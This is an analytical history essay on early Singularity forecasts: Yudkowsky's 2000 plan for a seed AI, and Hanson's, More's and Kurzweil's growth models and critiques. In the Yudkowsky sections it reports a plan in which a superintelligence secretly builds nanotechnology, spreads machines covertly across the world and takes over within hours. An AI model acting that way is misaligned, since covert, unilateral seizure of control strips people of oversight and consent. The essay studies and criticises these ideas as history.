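Vinge, Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil tried to predict when superhuman machines would arrive. Yudkowsky, who was twenty at the start of 2000, wanted to bring the date forward because he expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity first. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) sets out the inventions, organization and money he thought this would take. He called it "an interventionist timeline" because it described how to change the future rather than predicting it. He last revised the surviving version, which is on a mirror site, in April 2001.

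Yudkowsky's target was to finish the project by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He wrote that his date was "not the most likely" one, only the probable deadline for overtaking more destructive technologies, and he expected AI around 2020 if research continued at its existing pace. When he announced the plan to the Extropians list on 1 January 2000, in a post titled *SITE*, he qualified the 2010 date with "Assuming we get started soon". The plan's forecast that events could refute is about nanotechnology.

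### War as the default future

Yudkowsky expected nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world if nobody intervened. He predicted that many powerful organizations would develop military nanotechnology as fast as they could and immediately use it for blackmail or attack. Individuals inside and outside these organizations would try to steal the technology or seize power with it. He thought most people on Earth would probably die, and saw a significant chance that humanity would die out. He admitted that he found the descent into chaos hard to picture in detail. He could find no account of what nanotechnology could do at each stage of development, or of how long the necessary software would take to write.

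The world had lived with nuclear weapons for decades without a nuclear war, but Yudkowsky argued that nuclear weapons have built-in limitations that make war unlikely, and that nanotechnological weapons lack them. He was convinced partly by a paper on nanotechnology and international security by Mark Gubrud. Gubrud argued that nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate, but that self-copying factories would make a confrontation between near equals unstable. Each side would feel pressure to begin a full military build-up before the other did. Once large forces faced each other at close range at sea and in space, whoever struck first would have the advantage.

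Gubrud gave the same warning about weapons production fully automated by advanced AI, so the paper alone does not support building AI first. Yudkowsky also had to assume that a self-improving AI would become superhuman too quickly for any government to turn it into a weapon.

The argument had changed over the previous year. In *Major Technologies*, from January 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) most feared "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves without limit and consume everything in reach, and a nuclear war that the threat of nanotechnology might provoke. He suggested that nanotechnology researchers work in threes, because pairs were not safe enough, and take the best available truth tests. Ideally, the equipment would sit on the Moon next to a nuclear weapon, though he thought this unlikely. He expected matters to be settled one way or the other by 2025, or by 2005 at the earliest and 2040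 at the latest. By the time he wrote the plan, he considered deliberate war far more likely than an accident, and far deadlier.

Yudkowsky did not favor a ban on nanotechnology. He believed that trying to suppress a technology only does more damage, and that in any large group at least one person will do what others fear. He therefore wanted to reach superhuman intelligence first and let it keep the peace. He defined the goal as reached once some greater-than-human mind was strong enough to avert disaster and decide what came next.

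He added that people could not afford to be "picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get". That follows only if nearly any superhuman mind would be better for humanity than the war, and the plan contains little argument for this. Yudkowsky wanted the later versions of his software to have safe goals, but he left that decision to the engineers who understood the system best. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he realized between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. Building AI before nanotechnology therefore might not save humanity.

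### CRNS dates and the deadline

Yudkowsky derived the deadline by comparing CRNS ("Current Rate No Singularity") dates. A technology's CRNS date is the year it would arrive if progress continued at the current pace and no rival technology arrived first. For example, he assumed in his date for uploading that nobody would have nanotechnology to help with the scanning, and in his date for AI that nobody would have computers built by nanotechnology. The dates therefore estimate how far away each technology was in 2000, and most of them could never come true together.

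| Technology | CRNS date |
|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | about 2010 |
| Adults re-engineered to be more rational | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Headbands linking a brain to a computer | 2020 |
| People enhanced as children, old enough to contribute | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 |
| Widespread uploading | 2060 |

For the first date, Yudkowsky started from Drexler's prediction, quoted in *Wired* in 1995, that nanotechnology would arrive in 2015, and combined it with other experts' guesses. He gave a 95 percent chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020, a 65 percent chance between 2007 and 2015, and even odds by 2012. Reports of breakthroughs and large investments then led him to move the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier.

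On these figures AI was ten years behind nanotechnology. Yudkowsky thought money and programmers could close that gap, because AI was easy to invest in and fairly easy to speed up. Uploading was thirty years behind and much harder to speed up, so he considered it "basically impossible" for it to come first. He had already mentioned in 1999 that enhanced children would need time to grow up, and no amount of funding could fix that.

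AI and the headbands have the same date, and the re-engineered adults have one five years earlier, so the dates alone do not favour AI. Yudkowsky valued those adults mainly because they might be hard to corrupt, and he did not expect them to be superhuman. His case for AI over the headbands depends entirely on his judgement that programmers could speed up AI more easily than anyone could speed up a link between brains and machines.

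His range also explains why he preferred 2005. With even odds that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, a seed AI finished that year would come too late half the time. If the whole range moves two years earlier along with its midpoint, the 65 percent interval becomes 2005 to 2013. Half of the remaining 35 percent then falls before 2005, so finishing five years sooner would cut the risk of nanotechnology arriving first from one half to about one sixth.

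The arithmetic depends on the dates, which Yudkowsky called "just my numbers - best guesses" and mostly did not explain. The date for nanotechnology matters most. If he had put it at 2040, there would have been no deadline in 2010, and uploading would have been a serious alternative. Drexler's machines did not appear by 2010.

### The decision rule

Yudkowsky called the skill of choosing between possible futures "navigation". Underneath it lay the standard rule of expected value, which multiplies the value of each future by its probability and adds up the results:

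value of an action = sum of (probability of each future if one takes the action × value of that future)

In his example, action 1 leads to nanowar with a probability of 30 percent and to a Singularity with a probability of 50 percent. Action 2 lowers both, to 20 and 45 percent. He did not say how much each outcome was worth, and the choice depends on that. Suppose that a Singularity counts as 1 and everything else, including nanowar, as 0:

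action 1: 0.50 × 1 = 0.50
action 2: 0.45 × 1 = 0.45

Action 1 is better. Now suppose that nanowar counts as −1, so that it is as bad as a Singularity is good:

action 1: 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20
action 2: 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25

Action 2 is better. The answer changes when nanowar is valued at −0.5, so someone who thinks nanowar is more than half as bad as the Singularity is good should accept a lower chance of a Singularity in return for a safer world.

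Both calculations assign zero value to futures in which neither event has happened, which make up 20 percent of the total under action 1 and 35 percent under action 2. Elsewhere in the plan, Yudkowsky denied that such futures could last, writing that life as people knew it would end "either when we blow ourselves up or invent better minds". If he was right, every undecided future eventually becomes one or the other. Let s be the share of them that end in a Singularity. The total chance of a Singularity is then 0.50 + 0.20s under action 1 and 0.45 + 0.35s under action 2, so action 2 is better whenever s is more than one third. The relative values of the two outcomes no longer matter, because no others remain and everybody prefers the same one. On Yudkowsky's own premises, buying time could therefore be worth more than pushing directly towards the Singularity.

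Yudkowsky wrote that he had never used the arithmetic. He thought rough quantities, correct to within a factor of ten, were enough when one option was clearly better, and that navigation was the wrong tool when small changes in the assumptions reversed the answer. By that test it is the wrong tool for his own example, where both comparisons depend on a difference of 0.05. He took a set of rules of thumb from the formula. The first on his list was "Don't toast the planet; don't lose permanently," and another was to judge an action by how much it shifts the probabilities, whatever they were to begin with.

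Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to a dispute among transhumanists. Some preferred a Singularity through uploading because they thought minds that began as humans might be kinder than AIs. He argued that even if they were right, it would be irrational for them to sabotage AI research, because fighting between the two camps would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and nanowar more likely.

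### From a programming language to a seed AI

The four forecasters in the previous section expected software to follow once the hardware was good enough. Yudkowsky denied that a mind was a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". He thought building one would take more original design than any single project with realistic funding could manage. He therefore planned to make AI profitable early on, so that a whole industry would do most of the work. A small team would write the core, as small teams had written the basic protocols of the Web, and everyone else would fill it with content. The core would be open source, like the Linux operating system, so anyone could read, use and improve the code.

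Yudkowsky worked out the stages in reverse. *Coding a Transhuman AI* (1998) described the last machine, a seed AI called Elisson. In the early hours of 28 April 1999, he saw how to reach it from a programming language he was designing and decided to write the plan.

The language, Flare, would store programs, their data and their running state in XML, a text format that labels each piece of information with tags. The Singularity Institute (2001) proposed it as the first "annotative" language, because a programmer can add a new label to any part of an XML document without damaging what is already there. Yudkowsky believed that people think similarly, by noting arbitrary facts about things and acting on them. An AI could likewise attach its observations to a piece of code, such as the code's purpose, and use them later. Flare did not exist when he published the plan, and he admitted to "aggravated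 vaporware". He had half a megabyte of notes but no finished design.

The second component, Aicore, was a general framework for reasoning. To use it, a programmer would write a "domdule", or domain module, about one subject, such as a company's cash flow. The domdule would let the AI represent that subject, notice simple facts about it, understand how those facts bear on a goal, and invent designs that achieve the goal. Aicore itself would supply planning, prediction and the analysis of causes. An AI that had learned to look for anomalies in one subject could then, with a little experience, look for them in another. The first version would be unable to learn new subjects by itself or alter its own architecture.

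For a first product, Yudkowsky chose a tool for programmers rather than the usual promise to replace human experts, which had repeatedly attracted investors to AI and then disappointed them. He wrote that people have a visual cortex but no "codic cortex", so a programmer is like a blind painter filling in a picture pixel by pixel. An AI that understood source code could find bugs, and later versions of Flare would build some common sense into the language. By his account, information technology made up half of US capital spending, so companies would have a strong reason to adopt anything that made software cheaper. The cleverest part of the plan is that each improvement to the product would also make the AI better at understanding programs, which would help it improve itself because it was a program too.

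The approach also had a drawback that Yudkowsky saw but did not resolve. He thought that AI in general use throughout the economy could be "nearly as bad as nanotechnology", and declined to explain how in public, yet he planned to give the core of such an AI to everyone.

After a few years of this, he expected someone to build a self-optimizing compiler, an idea he credited to Dan Clemmensen, a fellow Singularitarian. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. This one would understand programs well enough to translate any language into Flare, and Flare into fast machine code. Programmers could then write an AI in clear, slow Flare and still run it at full speed. The AI could read every part of its own code and improve it.

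Yudkowsky did not think this would be enough. He expected a superbly optimized program with some interesting new tricks, but it would still be unable to do scientific research or hold a philosophical conversation. Creativity would have to come from the Elisson project, which he described as the deepest research humanity would ever face. The earlier stages would give that project tools, money and a large pool of skilled programmers, but would not solve its main problem. On that problem, he argued that if a massive search through all possible designs could in theory produce an innovation, a self-modifying mind that understood searching should be able to innovate in practice. The step from theory to practice is the difficult one, because a mind can understand how searching works without knowing which designs to try.

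### Eurisko and the leap past human level

Yudkowsky had one precedent for this, Eurisko, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. The program combined general rules of thumb with models of particular subjects, and it could modify its own rules. It did well at tasks as different as playing games and designing computer chips. Yudkowsky called it the best existing example of a seed AI, and of any AI. In his view, other projects had captured single aspects of thought, and only Lenat had tried to build a mind. He found this "oddly comforting" because it meant there was no long history of failure to explain.

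A single success is also weak evidence, and Lenat had helped Eurisko achieve it. He let the program run overnight, checked the results each morning and sometimes removed errors and unpromising rules. The success is therefore better evidence of what a person and a program can do together than of a program's ability to improve itself unaided. No outsider could settle the question in 2000, because Lenat had not released the code. Yudkowsky wrote that if he had, a thousand programmers would be playing with it.

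The code turned up after Lenat died in 2023. According to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, it had been in the archives of Stanford's AI laboratory all along, behind a password. In *EURISKO*, the programmer seveno4 has since published a copy that runs on a revived version of the original programming system. The account of the discovery describes the code as valuable to historians of AI but unlikely to be extended without a complete rebuild.

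Once Elisson showed real promise, Yudkowsky wanted the institute to quietly rent the best available supercomputer for a few days, for a couple of million dollars. He expected the AI to go straight past human level. He argued that human intelligence was where evolution had stopped, for reasons specific to evolution, and that an AI redesigning itself would follow a different curve, with no particular reason to level off at the same place. This is a fair argument against assuming a pause at exactly human level, though it does not rule out a pause somewhere else. He also argued that intelligence should rise most steeply around human level, because modern humans are better programmers than Neanderthals. Neanderthals had no computers to program, so the comparison does not help estimate how steep the rise would be.

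The superhuman AI would then build nanotechnology itself. Yudkowsky wanted a small laboratory ready in the institute's basement, with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. He thought a superintelligence could use that equipment to develop full molecular nanotechnology in about two days, or a couple of weeks at most. Tiny machines would spread secretly across the world until there were enough to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots.

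In *The next 100 months*, a message of October 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) described hour by hour the day he hoped for. On 8 January 2008, the seed AI would run on spare computing power donated by people around the world. It would break through at 9 a.m. and take over the basement laboratory at 10. By 2 p.m. the Singularity would have reached the whole planet, with "No time to panic." By January 2000 he had given up the idea of using donated computers, mainly because such a public experiment would invite protests and regulation.

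### Schedule and budget

Yudkowsky labelled all his development times "wild guesses". He hoped to release a first version of Flare within six months to a year, and a version stable enough for AI work within two years. He expected Aicore to do something impressive after two or three years, and a release fit for business to take another year. He did not expect many users for four years, and so called his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic". If the industry existed after those four years, he wrote, "it should be possible to do the rest of the work in six", which would meet the 2010 target.

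The rest of the work included the self-optimizing compiler and the seed AI. He scheduled neither, because he thought any such plans would have to be redone. Six years was just the time left before the deadline. The plan explains why he wanted to finish by 2010, but gives no independent reason to think that anyone could.

He estimated that the project needed about $100,000 to start, with $300,000 available so that it could last at least three years. This would pay two full-time developers, one working on Flare and Yudkowsky himself on Aicore. He thought two programmers were unlikely to bring about a Singularity. With around $10 million, the institute could employ whole teams and get through the Flare and Aicore stages if it had unlimited time. He thought that with $100 million to $1 billion it "should definitely be able to make it", perhaps even before the nanowar deadline. He hoped that rich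 sympathizers in Silicon Valley would provide most of the money.

### If nanotechnology came first

In the exchange that Hanson organized, Bostrom had argued that either technology would soon lead to the other. A superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly, and nanotechnology should make it easy to build computers more powerful than a brain. He expected neural networks or simulated evolution on such computers to produce a superintelligence, perhaps within a few years. If those methods failed, people might upload outstanding human brains and run them faster.

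Yudkowsky accepted most of this, including the idea that nanotechnology would supply enough computing power for AI, but he disagreed about the years in between. Bostrom expected rapid technical progress in that period, but thought complex machines would be so enormously hard to design that several years would pass before nanotechnology made most things. Yudkowsky expected the war to start then. If designing the machines was as hard as Bostrom thought, weapons would also have been slow to arrive, leaving more time to build an AI.

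Because it might already be too late to build AI before nanotechnology, Yudkowsky included several fallbacks in his plan. The most effective, he thought, was to design a "brute-force" seed AI in advance and run it as soon as nanotechnology produced powerful enough computers. It would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching through far more possibilities. The Singularity would then follow nanotechnology in little more than the time needed to build the new computers.

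His evidence was Deep Blue, which he believed had examined two billion chess moves a second to Kasparov's two. By that measure, it was a billionth as smart as Kasparov and still won. His figure for Deep Blue was ten times too high, but the corrected figure still supports his point that speed can make up for lower intelligence. Chess is a favourable case, though, because a program can always tell who has won. A program searching for improvements to its own mind would have no such simple test.

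Yudkowsky had other fallbacks to save the species if the AI was not ready. Engineers could design self-sufficient survival stations in advance, so that some people could escape into space before nanotechnology had military uses. As an emergency measure, doctors could attach tiny devices to the neurons of a volunteer, who might become intelligent enough to program the AI. Yudkowsky acknowledged that weapons would probably come before these devices, because machines that work safely inside a body are harder to build than weapons that work in the open air. If a nuclear war set civilization back by ten to fifty years, he wanted the survivors to find a record of AI research, perhaps in Australia, so that AI would have a better chance the next time.

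### The plan's first revision

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000. Five weeks later, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky declared large parts of the plan obsolete. In a note added at the top, he wrote that an AI industry might be unnecessary and that the institute no longer planned to work in the open. Instead, a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. He attributed the change to a better understanding of seed AI, set out in a new version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*. He kept the old strategy as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than he now believed.

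This reversed the central argument for the original strategy. In January Yudkowsky had written that a mind was too complex for any one project, but by September he thought one small team might manage it. He based the change on a revised theory of how such a program should work, without having built or tested one. The new strategy removed the danger of handing a powerful AI to everyone, but it also gave up the thousands of volunteers and the commercial income that were supposed to make a ten-year schedule possible.

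The Flare programming language project lasted longer than the strategy it came from. The Singularity Institute launched it in July 2001 under the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin. KurzweilAI's *XML-based ‘Flare’ programming language project launched* (2001) quoted Yudkowsky as saying that "Current programming tools for AI are inadequate". The institute was still designing the language then and hoped to write the first line of code in late August. It cancelled the project in 2003, and Yudkowsky later described everything he had written in 2002 or earlier as completely obsolete.

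## The view that change would be fast but gradual: Hanson, More and other critics

Yudkowsky expected his seed AI to pass human level within a few days on a rented supercomputer and to transform the planet soon afterwards. Hanson and More also expected superhuman machines, but they doubted that one machine could improve itself so quickly or that the rest of the world could change as fast. Hanson, an economist, argued mostly from the history of growth, while More argued from the way companies and institutions absorb new technology. Both still expected major change within the century, and by 2000 Hanson was forecasting an economy that might double every few weeks.

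### Why self-improvement need not run away

In his comment for the 1998 exchange, Hanson began with a picture that he thought lay behind much talk of an intelligence explosion. An engineer works on making itself 1 percent smarter, and each 1 percent gain lets it finish the next one sooner. Hanson noted that this assumes that intelligence multiplies productivity, so a smarter mind does the same mental work in less time, and that each further 1 percent takes as much work as the last. He agreed that on these assumptions intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time.

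He gave no numbers, but they are easy to supply. If the first step takes a time T, the second takes T/1.01, the third T/1.01², and so on. The total is

T × (1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + …) = T × 1.01/0.01 = 101T

If the first step takes a week, infinitely many steps fit into 101 weeks. The first doubling of intelligence takes half of that time and the next takes a quarter, so this is Yudkowsky's series of ever-shorter doublings divided into smaller steps.

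Now suppose that each step also takes 1 percent more work than the one before, because the engineer made the easiest improvements first. The extra work cancels the extra speed, so every step takes T and intelligence grows exponentially. If each step takes 2 percent more work, the steps get longer by about 1 percent each time, and intelligence rises in nearly a straight line.

| Extra work at each step | Time per step | Intelligence after 101T, starting from 1 |
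|---|---|---|
| none | shrinks by about 1% | infinite |
| 1% | stays the same | 2.7 |
| 2% | grows by about 1% | 2.0 |

For small steps, a single formula covers all three cases. If the work rises by β percent for each 1 percent gain in intelligence, I, then

growth rate of intelligence = k × I^(1 − β)

where k is a constant. Growth explodes if β is below 1, stays exponential if β equals 1, and slows down if β is above 1. A difference of one percentage point in how fast the work gets harder therefore separates an explosion from ordinary growth, and nobody had measured β for a machine that redesigns itself.

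Hanson cited observed processes in which improvement had slowed or stayed steady. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls off. Factory workers improve more and more slowly with practice. Average IQ scores rose greatly but steadily during the twentieth century. For decades, computers had made engineers much more capable without speeding up Moore's law, because their design tasks got harder as well. Damien Sullivan, another contributor to the exchange, told the Extropians list that engineers already used each chip to design a faster one. He saw no reason why the next stage of this loop should be explosive when the earlier stages had been exponential.

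The chip example is the best of these because it involves machines that help to improve machines. But it has an obvious weakness as a guide to seed AI, because the engineers' tools improved while their brains stayed the same.

Hanson's other main premise was that a one-time rise in intelligence gives a one-time rise in output. A smarter or faster mind makes some kinds of production cheaper, so the economy jumps to a higher level and then goes on growing at its old rate. Suppose output grows by 4 percent a year and faster minds suddenly raise it by half. The economy gains about ten years of growth at once, then continues to grow by 4 percent a year. Hanson accepted that a larger economy might also grow faster, but this feedback had operated for millennia, so the historical trend already included it. The premise limits the effect of a single improvement, but by itself it doesn't rule out much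 faster growth from a machine that keeps improving, because a long series of jumps is growth. The outcome again depends on how quickly the improvements get harder.

In *Singularity*, a message to the list, Hanson (1998) applied the same reasoning to Vinge's analogy with evolution. He took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster. He objected that growth had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while human neurons ran no faster, and that computers had become vastly faster in the past century without much effect on growth. Finney answered that computers still did too little of the world's thinking to matter, but would do most of it within a few decades. Hanson replied that an economy growing as fast as computing power would double perhaps every two years, which might still be too slow for Vinge's scenario.

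Yudkowsky rejected such comparisons. He expected a seed AI to reach what he called a Transcend Point, where each gain in intelligence makes the program efficient enough to produce another gain at least as large. This is roughly the threshold at β = 1. Hanson asked why an isolated program should find a long run of large, easy improvements when human experience suggested that these were very rare. Most growth had come from many small improvements made across the whole world economy. Yudkowsky answered that evolution had optimized people, whereas a seed AI would optimize itself, and that the two would follow entirely different paths.

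Hanson then asked what Yudkowsky based his forecast on, if not on other cases of growing intelligence. Yudkowsky's answer, as Hanson quoted it back to the list, was "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work". Yudkowsky thought that AI had advanced through a few big successes among many useless failures, and he expected a seed AI to alternate between sudden leaps and bottlenecks. Hanson replied that if half a dozen insights accounted for most of the progress, somebody could write them on one short page, and anyone who understood it would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else.

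The one-page test is less decisive than it looks, because an idea can be short and still take years to use well, as calculus does. Hanson's request for evidence was harder to meet, because Yudkowsky had no working program and was predicting a design's behaviour from his own theory of it. When Yudkowsky named Moravec and Drexler as people who agreed with him, Hanson asked why he could find no coherent published analysis. The two debated the question again in 2008.

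### What fast growth would require

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) asked what a new technology would have to do to make the world economy grow as fast as computing power, which had doubled about every two years for half a century.

Bottlenecks were one obstacle. Production requires land, energy, skilled workers, machines, distribution and legal approval, so a huge improvement in one of these usually improves the final product only slightly. Hanson wrote that even nearly free electricity would have only a minor effect at first, because most of the price paid for delivering the power rather than generating it. Computers had become cheap, but it was still expensive to train people who understood both computers and a particular business.

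Competition was another reason a new technology might not speed up growth. Investors start a project as soon as it looks barely worthwhile, because someone else will take the opportunity if they wait. This race to be first uses up most of the extra profit that a later, better-timed project would have earned. So a technology that makes a moderate number of projects much more productive may not raise the growth rate at all. To do that, it has to raise the return on the worst project that anyone still funds, which means improving almost every form of capital.

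Hanson put this into a small model. Let g be the growth of consumption per person, n the growth of population, and p the rate at which people discount the future. Let A be the total return on capital, s the share of capital that goes into making more capital, and i the share of an investment's return that the investor keeps. People who expect to be richer later demand a higher return before they will save, so

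i × A = p + g and g + n = s × A

If x stands for s/i, these combine into

total growth = g + n = x × (p − n)/(1 − x)

Hanson used 3 percent for p and 1.4 percent for population growth. With his 1995 savings figure of x = 68 percent, the formula gives total growth of 3.4 percent a year, which matches his data. In the model, growth becomes extremely fast as x approaches 100 percent, reaching about 14 percent a year at x = 90 percent and about 158 percent at 99 percent. Hanson estimated that x rose from 13 percent in 1750 to 34 percent in 1825, 50 percent in 1905 and 68 percent in 1995. If that trend continued, x would approach 100 percent around 2150.

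This requires no single invention, only a flow of new technologies that keeps creating enough good investments. The date is poorly supported, however, because it comes from a nearly straight line through four points, the earliest of which used data from two countries, and Hanson admitted that he did not know i. The model is more useful for showing that anyone who predicts a sudden takeoff needs to explain how one technology could raise the return on practically everything.

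### Growth modes and the next jump

Hanson's second method gave a much more dramatic answer. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) told the list in June that the economy might switch to a faster kind of growth within about fifty years and then double in anywhere from one month to four years. He developed the idea in a paper first written that September and revised in 2000.

The paper, Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divides economic history into growth modes, long eras in which output doubles at a roughly steady rate. Hanson mostly used world output figures by the economic historian Brad De Long, and added newer estimates of prehistoric population to reach back two million years. He was the first to study economic output, as opposed to population, over such a long period, according to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. To join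 an old mode, x, to a new one, y, he used the formula

output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When a equals 1, the old and new economies add together. The switch is sharp when a is larger, because the new mode replaces the old, and slow when a is close to zero, because each mode helps the other. Hanson's best fit put a at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, two modes that competed for the same land and labour. For the change from farming to industry, it was 0.094. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factories improved farming.

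| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 144 times |

The next mode follows by assuming that it will be faster than industry by a similar factor. Since 6.3 years is 329 weeks,

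329 ÷ 144 = 2.3 weeks and 329 ÷ 246 = 1.3 weeks

The speed-up from brain growth to hunting gives a figure between these. To estimate the date, Hanson assumed that industry would last for as many doublings as an earlier mode had. This gave 2067 and 2075 using the two earlier economic modes, and 2120 using brain growth. In one illustration, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040.

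In *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (March 2000), Hanson told the list that he now basically predicted a "singularity" within the next century. Three weeks later he called his forecast "fantastic and radical".

The figure of about two weeks depends heavily on the choice of curve. Hanson had also fitted a plain sum of four exponentials, with an average error of 1.8 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for his preferred curve. With the plain sum, the next doubling time could be anything from under three weeks to four years. He also tested both curves on the data up to 1900. The plain sum predicted that world output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century and his preferred curve predicted 22-fold, while actual growth was 37-fold.

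The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years also came from the curve. In 2000 the economy was doubling about every fifteen years, and Hanson explained the difference by saying the change to industry was still under way. Growth has not since reached a six-year doubling time. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson shortened the next doubling time from weeks to days, but wrote that history only "weakly suggests" it.

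It is also unclear whether the modes exist. *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* points out that fast modern growth could come from a new mode or from continuous acceleration. Hanson tested one simple curve of continuous acceleration. It had an average error of 10 percent, much worse than his modes, and it reached infinite output in 2004. Other accelerating curves might do better. Because there have been only two economic transitions, the history is much stronger evidence that growth rates can jump a hundredfold than it is for any estimate of the next jump.

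The pattern alone doesn't show what would cause another jump. In 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson proposed machines that could replace human workers. Farming, energy, transport and most other sectors were each too small a part of a rich economy for a revolution in any one of them to be enough. He thought that even radical nanotechnology would only make manufacturing equipment cheaper, and manufacturing was less than a tenth of American output. But wages made up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so machines that replaced workers would affect nearly everything, which was the condition he had set ten years earlier.

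Hanson compared the tasks in an economy to a landscape with the sea rising over it. Machines do the tasks under water and people do those on land. Usually each rise in the water floods a few tasks and makes the remaining human ones more valuable, as mass-produced cars raised the pay of car designers while ruining saddle makers. If machines came close to human ability across the board, the water would reach a wide plateau, and a small further rise would flood a huge number of jobs. Growth would then accelerate, even if machines never became smarter than people. Factories can make machine workers faster than families can raise human ones, computers get cheaper faster than the economy grows, and heavier use of computers would make them improve even faster.

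In the article, Hanson predicts a speed-up of between 60 and 250 times, so that an economy doubling every fifteen years would soon double in "a week to a month". But fifteen years divided by those factors is between three weeks and three months, and his range fits the older figure of 6.3 years better. He also wrote that, if the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear signs, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that.

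By the usual definition this is a soft takeoff, but only just. Hanson agreed with Yudkowsky that the future would be strange, but he expected the whole economy to accelerate from where it stood, rather than one machine to leap ahead of everyone within weeks. He based this on history, which, as he had told Yudkowsky in 1998, shows sudden changes in growth rates and not in levels.

### More's Surge

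More reached a similar conclusion with almost no mathematics. He granted that better hardware could easily speed up a human-level AI. But Vinge himself had observed that a very fast dog still could not play chess, and More thought that fast human-level minds would have limits too. They would have to run experiments and wait for the results, they would need the cooperation of slower people, and they would be no more imaginative than before. He expected a few such minds to make little difference to the world, and millions working together to bring impressively swift improvements but no sudden break.

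More argued that a truly superhuman mind would face many of the same delays. To change the world drastically, it would need plenty of money and the help of people, companies and other machines. Unless advanced robots and nanotechnology already existed, it would also have to wait for ordinary construction and manufacturing. In his view, the speed of change would depend on how many superintelligences were at work and how far they outperformed everyone else. He thought the most likely route was a closer union of people and computers, which would spread the new abilities widely. The result would be a Surge, an acceleration greater than any in history but never close to vertical.

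His best evidence was the computer. Businesses had used computers for decades, but clear productivity gains had appeared only in the previous few years, after companies reorganized their work around them. The example shows that users can take a long time to adapt to a powerful technology. It is less clear that the same delay would apply to a technology that could do the users' work itself.

Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, made the same objection mathematically. He wrote that adding a simple resistance term to any equation removes its singularity, and that the real world always has some resistance. He thought that those who went through a Singularity would still depend on everyone else for physical power. Vinge disagreed about this dependence, because superhuman beings would probably soon have their own infrastructure. His reply also applies to More's argument, since the constraints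 More described would slow change only while the machines needed human partners, factories and funds. Neither man said how long that would be. Vinge gave More no new argument for a fast transition.

### More and Kurzweil in 2002

Kurzweil gave More a fuller reply in a written dialogue in February 2002, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), where they compared their forecasts in detail. More separated three ideas: a point beyond which nobody can foresee anything, a runaway AI that leaves humans behind, and his own Surge. He expected only the Surge, after 2020 and probably before 2100, with a best guess around the middle of the century.

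More found Kurzweil's curves persuasive about how new technologies develop, but not about how quickly people would adopt them. Steel mills, electricity and the telephone had each taken decades to have their full effect. As a business consultant, he had watched companies buy powerful customer-management software and then fail with it because they did not change their procedures or their employees' incentives. Programming tools were also improving slowly. He expected the slower parts of technology and society to hold back the faster ones, perhaps by as little as two years or as much as twenty, though he admitted he had no formal way to estimate the delay.

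Kurzweil answered most of these points. He said that the world wars and the Great Depression had hardly disturbed the long-run trends, and that people were adopting each new technology faster than the one before. Companies that could not change would lose to those that could. Farmers who still ploughed with oxen had not slowed Intel down. He compared religious and cultural resistance to "stones in a stream" that the water flowed around. For instance, he thought the controversy over embryonic stem cells had pushed scientists towards better ways of converting one type of cell into another.

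The example of the oxen is a good answer to More only where the fast activity doesn't depend much on the slow one, and chips depend on software. Kurzweil estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, and the price-performance of processors every year. Over 24 years, that makes programmers 16 times as productive and gives processors about 17 million times the performance for the money. He found this encouraging because both were growing exponentially, and he pointed to speech recognition. In 1985, $5,000 bought a program that knew 1,000 words, and by 2002 a far more accurate one with 100,000 words cost $50. But if progress needs both hardware and software, his figures support More's view that the slower one sets the pace.

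Kurzweil also described an earlier correspondence with Moravec about whether the equations lead to a wall or a surge. They started from the model that Kurzweil also used in his 2001 essay, in which computing power, V, is proportional to knowledge, W. Without its constants this is V = W, and it gives exponential growth. If V = W² instead,

dW/dt = W², so W = 1/(t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at the time t₀

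Moravec had argued that independent inventions multiply each other's effects. If a better algorithm halves the work and a better chip design doubles the speed, together they give a fourfold gain. On that reasoning, computing power should rise much faster than in proportion to knowledge. He conceded that new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. The two men agreed that V = W was too pessimistic and Moravec's original formula too optimistic.

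Hanson had raised the same question about the self-improving engineer. If W takes the place of intelligence, V = W corresponds to β = 1 and V = W² to β = 0. Kurzweil was struck by how small a change in the assumptions separated exponential growth from growth that becomes infinite in a finite time. But he and Moravec treated V = W as too pessimistic, and so left out the cases Hanson had described, in which progress gets harder faster than minds get better.

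By the end, Kurzweil thought he and More were only about five years apart. He expected a machine to pass for human in conversation by 2029 but put the Singularity at 2045, close to More's best guess. Much of the apparent gap had come from comparing More's date for a posthuman world with Kurzweil's date for human-level machines. But More's range still ran to 2100, and he still denied that mathematics made the outcome inevitable.

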